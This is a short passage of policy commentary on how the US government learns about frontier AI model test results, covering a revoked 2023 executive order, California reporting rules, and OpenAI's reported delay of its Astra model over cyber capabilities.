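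The proposal relied on a 2023 executive order that required developers to report some test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California now requires some reports, but much of what the federal government learns still depends on companies choosing to tell it. In August 2026, OpenAI told the White House that it had already decided to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The government would gain most from hearing about a model while its developer is still undecided, but that is also when a company has the least reason to volunteer the information.
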